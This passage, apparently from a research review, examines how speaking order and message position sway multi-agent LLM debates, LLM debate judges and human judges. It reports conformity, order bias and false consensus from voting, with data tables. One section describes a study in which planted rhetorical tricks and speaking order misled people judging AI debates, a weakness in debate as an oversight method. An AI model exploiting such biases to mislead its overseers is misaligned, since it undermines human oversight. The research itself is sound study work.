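If GPT-4.1 would otherwise choose "not at fault" 25% of the time (odds of 1 to 3), reading that verdict from a peer in the same round raises the figure to about 75% (odds of 9.2 to 3). *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, a workshop abstract of the same experiments, describes GPT-4.1 as two to three times as resistant to change as the other models. This holds once GPT-4.1 has given a verdict, but it also followed earlier speakers more readily than the other two models did.

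Both findings make sense if GPT-4.1 mostly defends verdicts it has already given. In the simultaneous protocol, it has already given a verdict when it reads a peer's message, whereas in the sequential protocol it reads the message first. Much of the first speaker's advantage may therefore come from reaching the others before they have taken a position. Later speakers lack even the initial view that members have in Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model.

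The first speaker's advantage also depends on which model speaks second. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude second, about 40% of debates ended in the first round, compared with 66.1% when they answered in parallel. Claude apparently disagreed with GPT-4.1 more often when it had read GPT-4.1's verdict first. The two protocols used different instructions, which may account for part of the difference. In additional debates, DeepSeek-V3.2 was also less likely to choose a verdict that a peer had just given (odds ratio about 0.5).

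With three agents, the second speaker can strengthen or cancel the first speaker's influence. GPT-4.1 favored "not at fault" more than the others did. When it spoke first and Claude spoke last, more than 70% of the disputes ended with that verdict. When Claude spoke second, the effect disappeared. One explanation is that Gemini usually repeated the first speaker's verdict when it spoke second, so Claude faced two agents who already agreed. When Claude spoke second, it often introduced an alternative before a majority could form.

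### Telling the last speaker to resist

If a late speaker abandons its answer to accommodate the others, an instruction to stand firm might help. Xu and colleagues tested this with the stronger agent speaking last. They used prompts based on two of the Big Five personality traits, agreeableness (the tendency to accommodate others) and extraversion (which covers assertiveness and expressiveness). They gave a personality prompt either to the stronger agent or to both weaker ones and compared the results with teams without personality prompts.

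| Who received the prompt | Trait | Change in strong agent's influence share | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | Low agreeableness | +9.55 points | +1.64 points |
| Strong agent | High agreeableness | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weak agents | Low agreeableness | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Weak agents | High agreeableness | +3.76 | −0.02 |
| Strong agent | High extraversion | −3.04 | −2.21 |
| Strong agent | Low extraversion | −4.14 | −2.53 |
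| Weak agents | High extraversion | +3.92 | +0.09 |
| Weak agents | Low extraversion | +3.94 | +0.78 |

Making the stronger agent less agreeable worked best. It recovered a little under half of the influence the agent lost by speaking last, and about 70% of the lost accuracy. In the debate about shaft keys, Gemini 2.5 Flash now kept its correct answer and objected that the key's thickness follows from the choice of shaft. Both weaker agents switched to the correct answer in the second round.

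As described earlier, making the weaker agents more agreeable as well raised the stronger agent's influence share further but lowered accuracy. The weaker agents are sometimes right when the stronger agent is wrong, and if they give way too readily, they drop their correct answers along with their mistakes. If the group always adopted the answer the stronger agent gives alone, that agent's influence share would be 100% and the group's accuracy would be 62.32%. Unprompted debates were more accurate than that in either speaking order, so the weaker agents must have contributed something.

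Whichever agents received the extraversion prompt lost three or four points of influence, whether it made them more extraverted or less. The wording may be responsible, because both versions told agents how to express themselves when they revised an answer, and mentioning revision could have encouraged it.

The agreeableness prompts give even more direct instructions. The low version told the agent to "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided", so it may have worked because of that instruction and not because of a personality. Xu and colleagues checked this on teams of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, using a shorter prompt that named the trait without saying how to behave. With a less agreeable stronger agent, these teams had an influence share of 82.71% and an accuracy of 74.17%, the highest accuracy of any personality prompt in the check. Without a personality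 prompt, the same teams averaged 80.4% and 74.4% across the four benchmarks, so for this pairing naming the trait raised influence slightly and did not improve accuracy.

The remedy also requires the developer to know which agent is stronger, since accuracy fell by 2.42 points when the weaker agents received the same prompt. A developer who knows this could instead let the stronger agent speak first. In these experiments, accuracy was 68.78% when the stronger agent spoke first without a personality prompt, and 68.08% when it spoke last with a prompt to be less agreeable.

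### Whether the early lead lasts

The first speaker can shape how a discussion starts without deciding how it ends. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent debate four political topics. The agents made opening statements, debated for ten rounds and then made closing statements. Another model rated how strongly each statement agreed with a proposition, such as adopting strict gun control, on a scale from 1 to 7.

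Bandaru and colleagues tried all six speaking orders. The order had a statistically significant effect on the average ratings on abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and early rounds, all the agents tended to lean further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, their attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. The researchers don't report the size of the early effect, but because of it they had the neutral agent open all their main debates.

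The effect may have faded partly because each partisan agent's prompt gave it a party allegiance, which it could return to in every round whatever the first speaker had said. The way the program asked for closing statements may also have changed them. In a separate comparison, announcing the end of the debate shifted what the agents said, and Republican agents in particular moved toward the Democrats' position. Agents might therefore reach the same position after different openings because they respond to the same final prompt.

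The debates also ran for a fixed number of rounds, which gave the agents time to change their answers back. Debates that stop at the first agreement don't allow this. When GPT-4.1 repeated Claude's verdict in the first round, the discussion ended and Claude's early lead became the result. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the early lead lasted through all four rounds. Their pilot on 50 questions suggests that more rounds would have changed little, since accuracy and agreement among the agents had mostly leveled off by the fourth.

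### When taking turns helps

Reading earlier answers can be harmful when agents are supposed to judge a question independently, but it helps when they have to divide up a job. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* compared ways of organizing agents for planning tasks, such as moving an organization to a new security system. In the sequential version, agents worked in a fixed order, and each read the finished work of those before it, then chose a role or sat out. In the centralized version, one agent assigned all the roles and the others worked in parallel.

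Sixteen agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 for quality when they took turns in a fixed order and 0.767 with a central coordinator. A judge model scored quality out of 1, based on accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.829 in a fixed order and 0.738 with a coordinator, and GLM-5 scored 0.800 and 0.713.

A smaller trial with eight GPT-4.1 mini agents included two arrangements without a coordinator or a speaking order. Agents that announced their intended roles and then worked in parallel scored 0.510, and agents that saw only a record of roles from earlier tasks scored 0.503, compared with 0.724 for the fixed order. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* attributes the fixed order's higher score to the information each agent receives. An agent that sees what others have already done doesn't have to guess which parts are missing, while agents that choose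 roles at the same time may duplicate one another's work.

This is a good argument for letting agents build on finished work, but it doesn't show that the first agent's influence was harmless. The experiment did not compare different orders. If the first agent framed a task badly and the other 15 built on that framing, the result might still have beaten a poorly coordinated plan. Working in sequence is also slow, because each agent has to wait for all the earlier ones.

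Speaking order raises a different problem when the protocol lets one agent decide the group's answer. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, trained three small models to work in sequence, with rewards based on the public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared benefit. Each model contributed once, and the last contribution became the group's answer. They tested all six orders of Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and the much smaller SmolLM2 1.7B, both when agents saw only the previous contribution and when they saw all earlier ones.

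| Last model | Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) | Accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school math) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69–78% | 93–96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74–77% | 90–91% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 44–56% | 61–72% |

Ending with the smallest model, SmolLM2, was clearly harmful. Teams that did so scored lower than their best member, Qwen3-8B, which alone scored 66% on MMLU and 89% on GSM8K when asked to reason step by step. SmolLM2 often failed to produce the right answer even though it was given the other models' work.

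This effect comes from a rule about whose answer counts, and it is separate from any advantage an agent gains when its message appears last in what others read. The choice of opener made much less difference in the same experiment. When either of the larger models spoke last, swapping the first two speakers changed accuracy by at most three points. A capable last agent could apparently correct most of a weak opener's mistakes, as long as it still had the authority to overrule the opener.

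## Being placed last in what other agents read

In a simultaneous debate, the agents finish their answers before the program shows them to the other agents. A researcher can therefore reorder the answers without changing their content and see whether those agents react differently.

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* reports this test on groups of ten copies of one model, using Du and colleagues' debate design with one round of revision. Every peer's answer had the same heading, as in Du and colleagues' math prompts, so labels can't explain the results. The researchers compared four arrangements: a fixed order, a random order, correct answers first ("Truth First") and correct answers last ("Truth Last"). The last two require the answer key, so nobody could use them in practice, but they show how much the order can matter.

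### How much the order changed

The table compares accuracy in an ordinary debate with accuracy under Truth Last. The tasks were working out the order of objects from clues, recognizing shapes from text descriptions, and solving math problems from the MATH500 benchmark.

| Model | Logical deduction | Geometric shapes | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.2% → 64.0% | 25.2% → 48.0% | 69.6% → 76.2% |
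| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% → 81.8% | 64.8% → 76.0% | 74.4% → 80.4% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 58.4% → 72.8% | 50.8% → 62.4% | 51.2% → 53.2% |
| GLM-4-FlashX | 60.4% → 70.0% | 49.2% → 62.0% | 53.4% → 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.0% → 89.6% | 65.2% → 89.6% | 87.2% → 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.6% → 99.6% | 79.6% → 81.6% | 90.2% → 92.2% |
| qwen-turbo | 82.4% → 91.6% | 58.4% → 64.8% | 78.2% → 80.2% |
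| qwen-plus | 94.0% → 94.0% | 65.2% → 69.6% | 79.8% → 80.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% → 90.4% | 72.2% → 76.0% | 76.4% → 76.4% |

The average gain over the 27 comparisons is 7.8 points. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with the two Qwen2.5 models on logic and shapes, and Truth Last clearly beat the other arrangements.

Fixed and random orders did not differ significantly in accuracy. When the agents are identical, a fixed order doesn't put correct answers in any particular position, so it is equivalent to one randomly drawn order. The effects of order averaged out in this comparison, so a developer who looked only at these two conditions might wrongly conclude that order is irrelevant. The agents agreed less afterwards with random orders, as shown by higher entropy, which is 0 when all ten agents give the same answer and 0.92 when they split eight, one and one.

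Truth Last made no difference in three of the 27 comparisons. In one, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on logic, ordinary debate already got 99.6% right, which left almost no room for improvement. That explanation is weaker for qwen-plus, which got 94.0% right with ordinary debate, and it doesn't work for GPT-4o mini on MATH500, which got 76.4%.

But the real ceiling may be lower than 100%. Rearranging answers can help only if at least one agent has the right answer and another has a wrong one, so it can't help when all ten copies make the same mistake. This doesn't fully explain GPT-4o mini's result either. A majority vote among separate answers, known as self-consistency, raised its MATH500 score from 69.8% to 76.2%, so its copies must have disagreed on a fair number of problems.

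The smallest gains from Truth Last mostly belong to the stronger models, perhaps because speaking order affects them less. The results on shapes suggest another factor. Three models scored about 65% in ordinary debate, so they had about the same room to improve, yet Truth Last added 4.4 points for qwen-plus, 11.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 24.4 for the smaller DeepSeek model. The models that gained more had also gained more from voting without debate, which improved on a single answer by 2.4, 7.0 and 11.6 points respectively. Voting can help only when copies of a model disagree, so disagreement may also affect the gains from Truth Last. Counting the questions on which each group's answers were mixed would show how much of the difference between models disagreement explains.

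### Outnumbered answers that still win

The researchers then measured how many later answers it takes to overturn earlier ones. They chose three logic questions on which Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer and one particular wrong answer about equally often, and collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions to each. They showed the model all 40 solutions of one kind, added solutions of the other kind below them one at a time, and sampled 50 replies at each step.

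One question lists clues about seven vehicles and asks which is the second-newest. The station wagon is the newest, the sedan is the third-newest, and the minivan is newer than the sedan, so the answer is the minivan. The table gives the percentage of correct replies from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Question | First 40 solutions | No opposing solutions | 10 added below | 20 added below | 40 added below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
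| Vehicles | Correct | 100% | 50% | 22% | 0% |
| Vehicles | Incorrect | 0% | 62% | 78% | 94% |
| Fruit prices | Correct | 100% | 52% | 32% | 4% |
| Fruit prices | Incorrect | 0% | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| Books on a shelf | Correct | 98% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Books on a shelf | Incorrect | 2% | 52% | 68% | 78% |

When the model read 40 correct and 40 incorrect solutions, it answered correctly at least 78% of the time if the correct ones came last, and almost never if the incorrect ones did. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* reports that about 20 later solutions are needed to undo half the effect of 40 earlier ones. The detailed results suggest that fewer are needed, since ten were often enough. With 20, the model gave the later answer most of the time, even though the earlier solutions outnumbered the later ones two to one.

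When the researchers alternated correct and incorrect solutions, accuracy rose and fell with each addition. When the model saw two solutions to the vehicle question, with the incorrect one last, 6% of its replies were correct. Adding a second correct solution below them raised this to 94%, although it also gave the correct side a majority. The pattern persisted in larger groups, where one more solution hardly changed the balance. With 71 to 80 solutions to the same question, the model averaged 76% accuracy when a correct solution came last and 62% when an incorrect one did.

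This is strong evidence that an answer's position in the prompt can outweigh the number of solutions supporting it, but only for small models under unusual conditions. The tests used only Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, on questions the 7B model was uncertain about, and 80 worked solutions make a very long prompt. A model that makes poor use of the early part of a long text would show the same pattern. The effect is smaller in the ten-agent debates, which are closer to ordinary use.

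### Putting the most popular answer last

A developer who doesn't know the right answer needs a substitute for it. The method that the researchers propose, Multi-Agent Debate Consistency (MADC), uses agreement. Let Vᵢ be the answer that agent i gave in the latest round. The agent's score is

Σ Pr(Vᵢ = Vₖ), summed over every other agent k.

If every agent has given one answer, an agent's score is the number of other agents that gave the same answer. Before each round of debate, the program sorts the agents by score and puts the highest-scoring agent last.

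Suppose ten agents give answer A five times, B three times, and C and D once each. Each agent that answered A scores 4, each that answered B scores 2, and the other two score 0. The answers are sorted from lowest score to highest, so agents read C and D first, then the three Bs, then the five As. MADC doesn't change the wording of the answers or the instructions, so a developer can add it to an existing debate system with almost no extra work.

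MADC raised accuracy in 24 of the 27 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other three, but the average gain was 2.3 points, less than a third of Truth Last's. GPT-4o mini gained 2.0 points on logic, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 1.6.

MADC's three largest gains, of 8.8 to 9.6 points, all came where ordinary debate had done worse than a simple vote. On logic, for example, the smaller DeepSeek model scored 86.8% by voting and 76.0% by debating, and MADC raised the debate score to 85.2%. Much of the benefit in those cases may come from recovering accuracy that debate had lost relative to voting, which takes less computation. Plain voting still beat MADC in five of the 27 comparisons.

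A more basic objection is that MADC puts the most popular answer last, where it has the most influence, although that answer already has the most supporters. If B is correct in the example above, MADC puts five copies of a wrong answer after it, whereas Truth Last would put B last. Qwen2.5-3B's most common answer on shapes was right only 28.8% of the time in the voting test, so MADC probably put a wrong answer last on about seven in ten questions. MADC gained 3.2 points on shapes, compared with 22.8 for Truth Last. It may have avoided a loss only because the group would have got most of the questions where a wrong answer came last wrong in any order.

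Small models already follow the majority without this added influence. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran three-round debates, each among ten copies of a model with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On difficult exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round 85.5% of the time. At least one agent had the correct answer on 74.3% of the questions, but the groups got only 60.7% right. When the agents revised their answers without seeing their peers' answers, they got 66.7% right.

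Bertalanič and Fortuna listed the peers' answers in the opposite order, with the most confident agent first. They found that this agent had some extra influence, but its confidence score was also visible, so the result doesn't show that being listed first increases influence. They name the order as a possible confound.

Answers can also be sorted by the models' track records instead of by popularity. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had one model, AceReason-Nemotron, read five other models' answers and write a final one. They listed the answers from the least accurate model to the most accurate, in the reverse order, or at random.

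| Benchmark | Most accurate last | Most accurate first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition math) | 52.4% | 50.0% | 49.8% |
| CLadder (causal reasoning) | 80.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 40.6% | 38.5% | 40.1% |

Putting the most accurate model last helped by about one to two points compared with putting it first. Compared with a random order, it helped by less than a point on two of the three benchmarks. When the prompt also stated each model's accuracy, the order no longer mattered on MMLU-Pro but still mattered on the other two. Ranking the models beforehand requires a set of questions with known answers. The method doesn't automatically favor a majority, but the gains are small and come from a single reader that took no part in a debate.

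### Why first speakers and last answers can both win

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Xu and colleagues, whose stronger agents lost influence when they spoke last, because the two experiments changed different things. Xu and colleagues changed the speaking order, which, as they also point out, can change what the agents write. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* changed only where the answers appeared in the text. It sometimes describes the agents at the bottom as "speaking later", but they had written their answers at the same stage as everyone else.

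The question about packs of pens shows how the two effects can work together. If all three agents answer in parallel, the program receives one six and two sevens, and can put a seven last. If they take turns, starting with the agent that answers six, and each later agent defers to the one before it, all three answer six. The message placed last may still have the most influence, but it now repeats the first speaker's answer.

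An advantage for the last position could therefore help even the first speaker, once the others have repeated its answer. It would help the last speaker only if that agent had kept its own view until its turn. This would also explain why telling a late-speaking agent to resist changing its view restored some of its influence.

This account fits both sets of results, but neither experiment tested it. The experiments also used different models, and one used groups of identical agents while the other mixed strong and weak ones. These differences may explain some of the apparent conflict.

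### An experiment that would separate the two

To measure both effects, a researcher could vary speaking turn and display position independently. Suppose A and B are copies of one model that gave different answers to a question when each answered alone. One of them writes first, and the other reads that message before writing its own. A third copy, C, then reads both messages and answers. The researcher chooses who writes first and, separately, whose message appears at the bottom of what C reads.

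The table shows A's share of influence over C's answers, using invented effect sizes. Starting from an even split, writing first adds 15 points to A's share and writing second subtracts 15, while being at the bottom adds 5 and being at the top subtracts 5.

| When A writes | Where C sees A's message | If only the turn matters | If only last place matters | If both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Top | 65% | 45% | 60% |
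| First | Bottom | 65% | 55% | 70% |
| Second | Top | 35% | 45% | 30% |
| Second | Bottom | 35% | 55% | 40% |

Ordinary debate software prints messages in the order the agents write them, so it produces only the first and last rows. If both factors matter, a researcher comparing those rows would see 60% against 40% and report a 20-point advantage for speaking first. The true advantage would be 30 points, but a 10-point advantage for being placed last hides part of it. With all four rows, the researcher could measure each effect separately.

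Being printed last should make a difference if B, the second writer, has kept its own answer, but it can hardly matter if B has copied A's, because C then reads the same answer twice. Finding an effect of position only when B keeps its own answer would support the idea that first speakers win by changing what later agents write.

A reply that begins "I agree with the solution above" makes no sense when the program prints it at the top, and it reveals to C which agent wrote first. To avoid this, the researcher could ask each agent for a self-contained solution and put the same heading above both.

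No published study appears to have run all four conditions with debating agents. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) uses a similar crossed design to separate the effect of reading order from that of a source's authority. Its prompts give Gemma 4 an official guideline and a team update with different recommendations, and the researchers swap both the order of the two texts and the recommendation in each. Both texts are fixed in advance, though, so neither can influence the other.

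*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) separately tested list position and arrival time in a simulated market where AI assistants buy from businesses. A business's position in the search results had a fairly modest effect, but the first offer to arrive had a large advantage. GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time in one scenario and the third offer 13.3% of the time, and in some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first. The assistants often accepted an offer without waiting to compare it with others. A debating agent normally reads everything available before it answers, so the first speaker's advantage in a debate must have a different cause.

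### Reading order in newer models

Most of the models in the ten-agent experiment are now several generations old, and later tests of reading order don't consistently favor the last position. The first position had the advantage in *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which gave six open-weight models a multiple-choice question followed by two short texts, one correct and one false. The results include only questions that a model answered correctly both without any text and with the correct text alone. The models switched to the false text's answer 38.1% of the time when that text came first, and 3.9% of the time when the correct text came first.

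The setup was very different from a debate. The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning, and each text they read was a bare claim. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, agents read long worked solutions and then wrote out their own.

Tests on larger recent models also point in different directions:

- *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) reports that earlier evidence carried more weight in all seven models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.
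- *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) moved one piece of evidence among ten positions. Claude Opus 5 gave a lower probability when it came first than when it came later, while GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear difference.
- In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose between two software tools with neutral descriptions. OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first one listed in 80% to 97% of trials, and Claude did so in only 21%.
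- *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most models when they chose from 48 songs in random order. People showed more.

The results don't necessarily conflict, because weighing evidence is a different task from picking a song. They do rule out a general rule that language models favor whatever they read last.

Even a single model can favor the first option in some cases and the last in others. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked three older models to compare résumés and paint colors of similar quality. The models tended to prefer the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The study did not test arguments, but if the same is true of them, the order in which a group's arguments are printed could favor one agent on easy questions and another on hard ones.

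The prompt's layout also affects how much position matters. *Mixing Matters* (2026) tested how well models find an answer at different positions in a set of documents. One alternative prompt template reduced the advantage of the first position in a Transformer, the standard design for language models, from 7.0 points to 0.5. In state-space models, a different design, putting the question both before and after the documents created a first-position advantage of about 10 points where there had been none. The debate prompts in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* state the question only once, at the top, before the peers' answers. Repeating it after those answers could change how much the last one counts, even with the same agents and order.

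## Distorted results in debate judging, voting and review

Discussions among agents usually feed into a decision, such as a judge naming a winner, a program counting votes, or a manager approving a report. If labels or speaking order sway the agents or the judge, these decisions can be less accurate. The agents can also seem to confirm one another when they have only copied (false agreement), and an agent or model can be rated higher or lower than its work deserves (wrong credit).

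These harms can occur separately. Suppose Agent 1 answers the pens question first, correctly saying seven, and the other two agents repeat it without checking. Accuracy doesn't suffer, but the unanimous vote reflects only one calculation. A developer who rates agents by how often the group adopts their answers may also credit Agent 1 with persuading two agents that would have answered seven anyway.

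### Early judges favored the last word

In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pick the winners of debates from debate.org, a website where the audience votes on the result. To separate the models' biases from patterns in the data, they assembled 1,300 debates in which Pro and Con each spoke last half the time and each won half the time, regardless of which side spoke last.

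As a debate judge, GPT-3.5 favored whichever side the final question named second. It also favored the side that spoke last in the debate, and its choices depended on the labels. It chose Con more often when Con was labeled "B" rather than "A", and "−1" rather than "1". The table shows the share of debates in which it chose Pro, calculated from the published counts. The question named Pro first in all of these debates, and an unbiased judge would choose Pro about half the time in every cell.

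| Labels for Pro and Con | Chose Pro when Pro closed | Chose Pro when Con closed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60.6% | 33.5% |
| P and C | 62.5% | 28.6% |
| 1 and −1 | 36.8% | 10.9% |
| Pro and Con | 64.7% | 36.8% |

Pro gained 26 to 34 percentage points from closing the debate and lost 23 to 24 points when the labels were changed from A and B to 1 and −1.

On a separate sample that kept the website's mix of winners, the same change of labels lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 82.0% to 72.1%. GPT-4 was most accurate with 1 and −1 (86.2%) and least accurate with Pro and Con (79.7%), so developers could not have relied on one set of labels for both models.

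The models' preference for the closing side is harder to detect in the website's own mix of debates, because the closing side won more often there. Always picking the closing side would be right 67.5% of the time, so a judge that favors the last speaker can score well on this data. Audiences may share the models' preference, or closing may be a real advantage, since nobody can answer the last speech.

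*Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports a more extreme case from university debating competitions in which two opening teams finish speaking before two closing teams start. GPT-4 judged 22 debates three times each. Of its 66 verdicts, 56 went to the team that spoke last and 10 to the other closing team. It never chose an opening team, although opening teams held 24 of the 38 winning places.

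GPT-4 named a winning team 34.9% of the time. Most of the debates had two winning teams, so random guessing would have succeeded about 43% of the time. Liang, Ye and colleagues suspect that the last speakers seemed more convincing because they could rebut everyone without being rebutted. They did not reorder the speeches to check. The transcripts averaged about 15,000 tokens, or word fragments, so GPT-4 may instead have made poor use of the early part.

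### Smaller effects, and a missing baseline

Later systems have been less sensitive to order. In *Debate-to-Detect* (Han, Zheng and Tang, 2025), GPT-4o agents debated whether a news story was real or fake. Each side gave an opening statement and a rebuttal, then the two sides had a free exchange before their closing statements. One judge agent then summarized the debate, and five others each scored it on a single criterion, such as factuality, by dividing seven points between the sides.

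In a test of the system on 100 fake and 100 real stories, reversing the speaking order changed 12 of the 200 verdicts. Renaming the sides "Supporter" and "Skeptic" instead of "Affirmative" and "Negative" changed nine. In all of these cases the judges' scores moved by at most five points out of 35, so the verdicts that changed were close.

Even these small numbers may overstate the effects. The agents wrote a new debate each time, with random sampling, and the test had no condition that reran the debate unchanged, so some of the 12 and nine changes would probably have happened anyway. Han and colleagues also don't report which side gained, so the changes could reflect a preference for one position or instability.

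### Tests on newer judges

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested newer models on harder decisions, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed. Models wrote arguments for both parties, and 20 judge set-ups, which differed in model or amount of reasoning, each chose a winner. The researchers then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments.

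The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The table shows six of the 20 judges. The last column shows how often each judge gave its most common answer to a case when given no arguments.

| Judge | Winner changed after reversal | Chose the party listed first | Gave its usual answer without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11.2% | 51.3% | 92% |
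| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 50.9% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18.1% | 43.5% | 97% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning version | 24.1% | 56.9% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.4% | 35.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 72% |

A judge can change its verdict without preferring one position. GPT-5 nano changed its verdict most often, yet it chose the first party almost exactly half the time, much as a judge choosing at random would. Mistral Small showed a clear position bias, choosing the second party in nearly two thirds of trials.

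The last column can be used to estimate ordinary variation between runs. If a judge gives its usual answer 92% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree in at most 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 15% of cases. Reversing the parties changed 11% of Gemini's verdicts, which could therefore be ordinary variation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, two runs of the same prompt would disagree in at most 6% of cases, but reversing the parties changed 18% of its verdicts. The comparison is approximate because arguments might make a judge's verdicts more or less stable.

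Evidence from other judging tasks is mixed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of its five language-model judges from 2026 and concludes that the problem has almost disappeared from such models. But *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When required to pick a winner, GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times, and so reversed its verdict, in 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 53%.

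Those two models date from 2025, which may explain part of the conflict. The closeness of the candidates probably matters too, because position can sway a judge much more when the choice is close than when one candidate is clearly better. A low rate of reversals on easy comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a judge will treat two well-matched debaters fairly.

### People who judge AI debates

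Order may sway human judges as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story, and decided which side was right.

The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In most of the debates, the researchers had planted rhetorical tricks, such as needless jargon, on one side. In the 72 judgments of debates without tricks, the gap was wider, at 75% against 32%.

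However, the correct side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so comparing the two speaking positions also means comparing different pairs of stories. Accuracy varied widely between stories, as the table shows for the participants who explained their choices.

| Story | Correct side spoke | People who judged correctly | Models that judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 3 of 6 |
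| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 5 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 3 of 6 |

People may have done better on the first two stories because the correct side spoke first, or because those stories were easier. The very small p-value doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers calculated it using participants as the sample, and there were only four stories. Running every story in both orders would have separated the effect of speaking order from that of story difficulty.

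The last column shows how six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, judged the versions without tricks. They chose the first speaker in only nine of 24 verdicts, so they showed no sign of the preference for the first speaker that people seemed to have. But there were few verdicts, and story and order were linked here too, so the result doesn't prove that the models prefer the second speaker.

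### What copying does to a vote

A vote can go wrong even without a biased judge. In the earlier example, three agents are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so a majority of independent votes is right 78.4% of the time. Suppose instead that Agent 1 votes first, and each of the others copies it with probability c and otherwise answers independently.

If Agent 1 is right, a later agent is right with probability c + 0.7(1 − c), and the group needs at least one of the two to be right. If Agent 1 is wrong, a later agent is right with probability 0.7(1 − c), and the group needs both. When c is one half, these probabilities are 0.85 and 0.35, so the majority is right with probability

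0.7 × (1 − 0.15²) + 0.3 × 0.35² = 0.684 + 0.037 = 0.721.

For any value of c, the result simplifies to

0.7 + 0.084 × (1 − c)².

The 0.084 is the group's gain over a single agent when its members vote independently. Because (1 − c) is squared, copying half the time removes three quarters of that gain.

| How often later agents copy | Majority is right | Vote is unanimous | A unanimous vote is right |
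|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.4% | 37% | 93% |
| Half the time | 72.1% | 63% | 80% |
| Always | 70.0% | 100% | 70% |

Copying makes unanimous votes more common and less reliable. If three agents that are each right 70% of the time give the same answer, a developer who assumes they voted independently will put the chance that it is right at 93%, when it may be only 70%. The error grows with the size of the group. If ten such agents independently say yes, the chance that the answer is yes is over 99.9%, but if nine of them copied the first, it is still 70%.

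This can happen even when agents reason carefully. Agent 3's own reasoning may point to no after Agents 1 and 2 have independently answered yes. If Agent 3 considers all three equally reliable, it should still answer yes, because two opinions outweigh one. Agent 4 then sees three votes for yes, but the third adds no new information. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* traces this idea to economics research from 1992 on people who discount their own judgment after seeing what others chose.

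The calculation assumes that agents copy blindly and are equally able, and changing either assumption can reverse the result. If Agent 1 is right 90% of the time and the others 70%, independent voting is right 86.8% of the time and always copying Agent 1 is right 90%. This fits what Xu and colleagues found, which is that groups were slightly more accurate when the stronger agent spoke first. Agents that copy good arguments more readily than bad ones can also beat an independent vote, as debate did on arithmetic in the experiments of Du and colleagues. But even when copying raises accuracy, the number of matching votes overstates the evidence.

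### Agreement that adds little evidence

Real groups show the same pattern. *POIROT* (2026) had agents vote on which member of their own team had caused a failure. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, the vote was unanimous in 0% to 39% of cases when agents voted separately, and in 30% to 79% when they first read one another's self-assessments.

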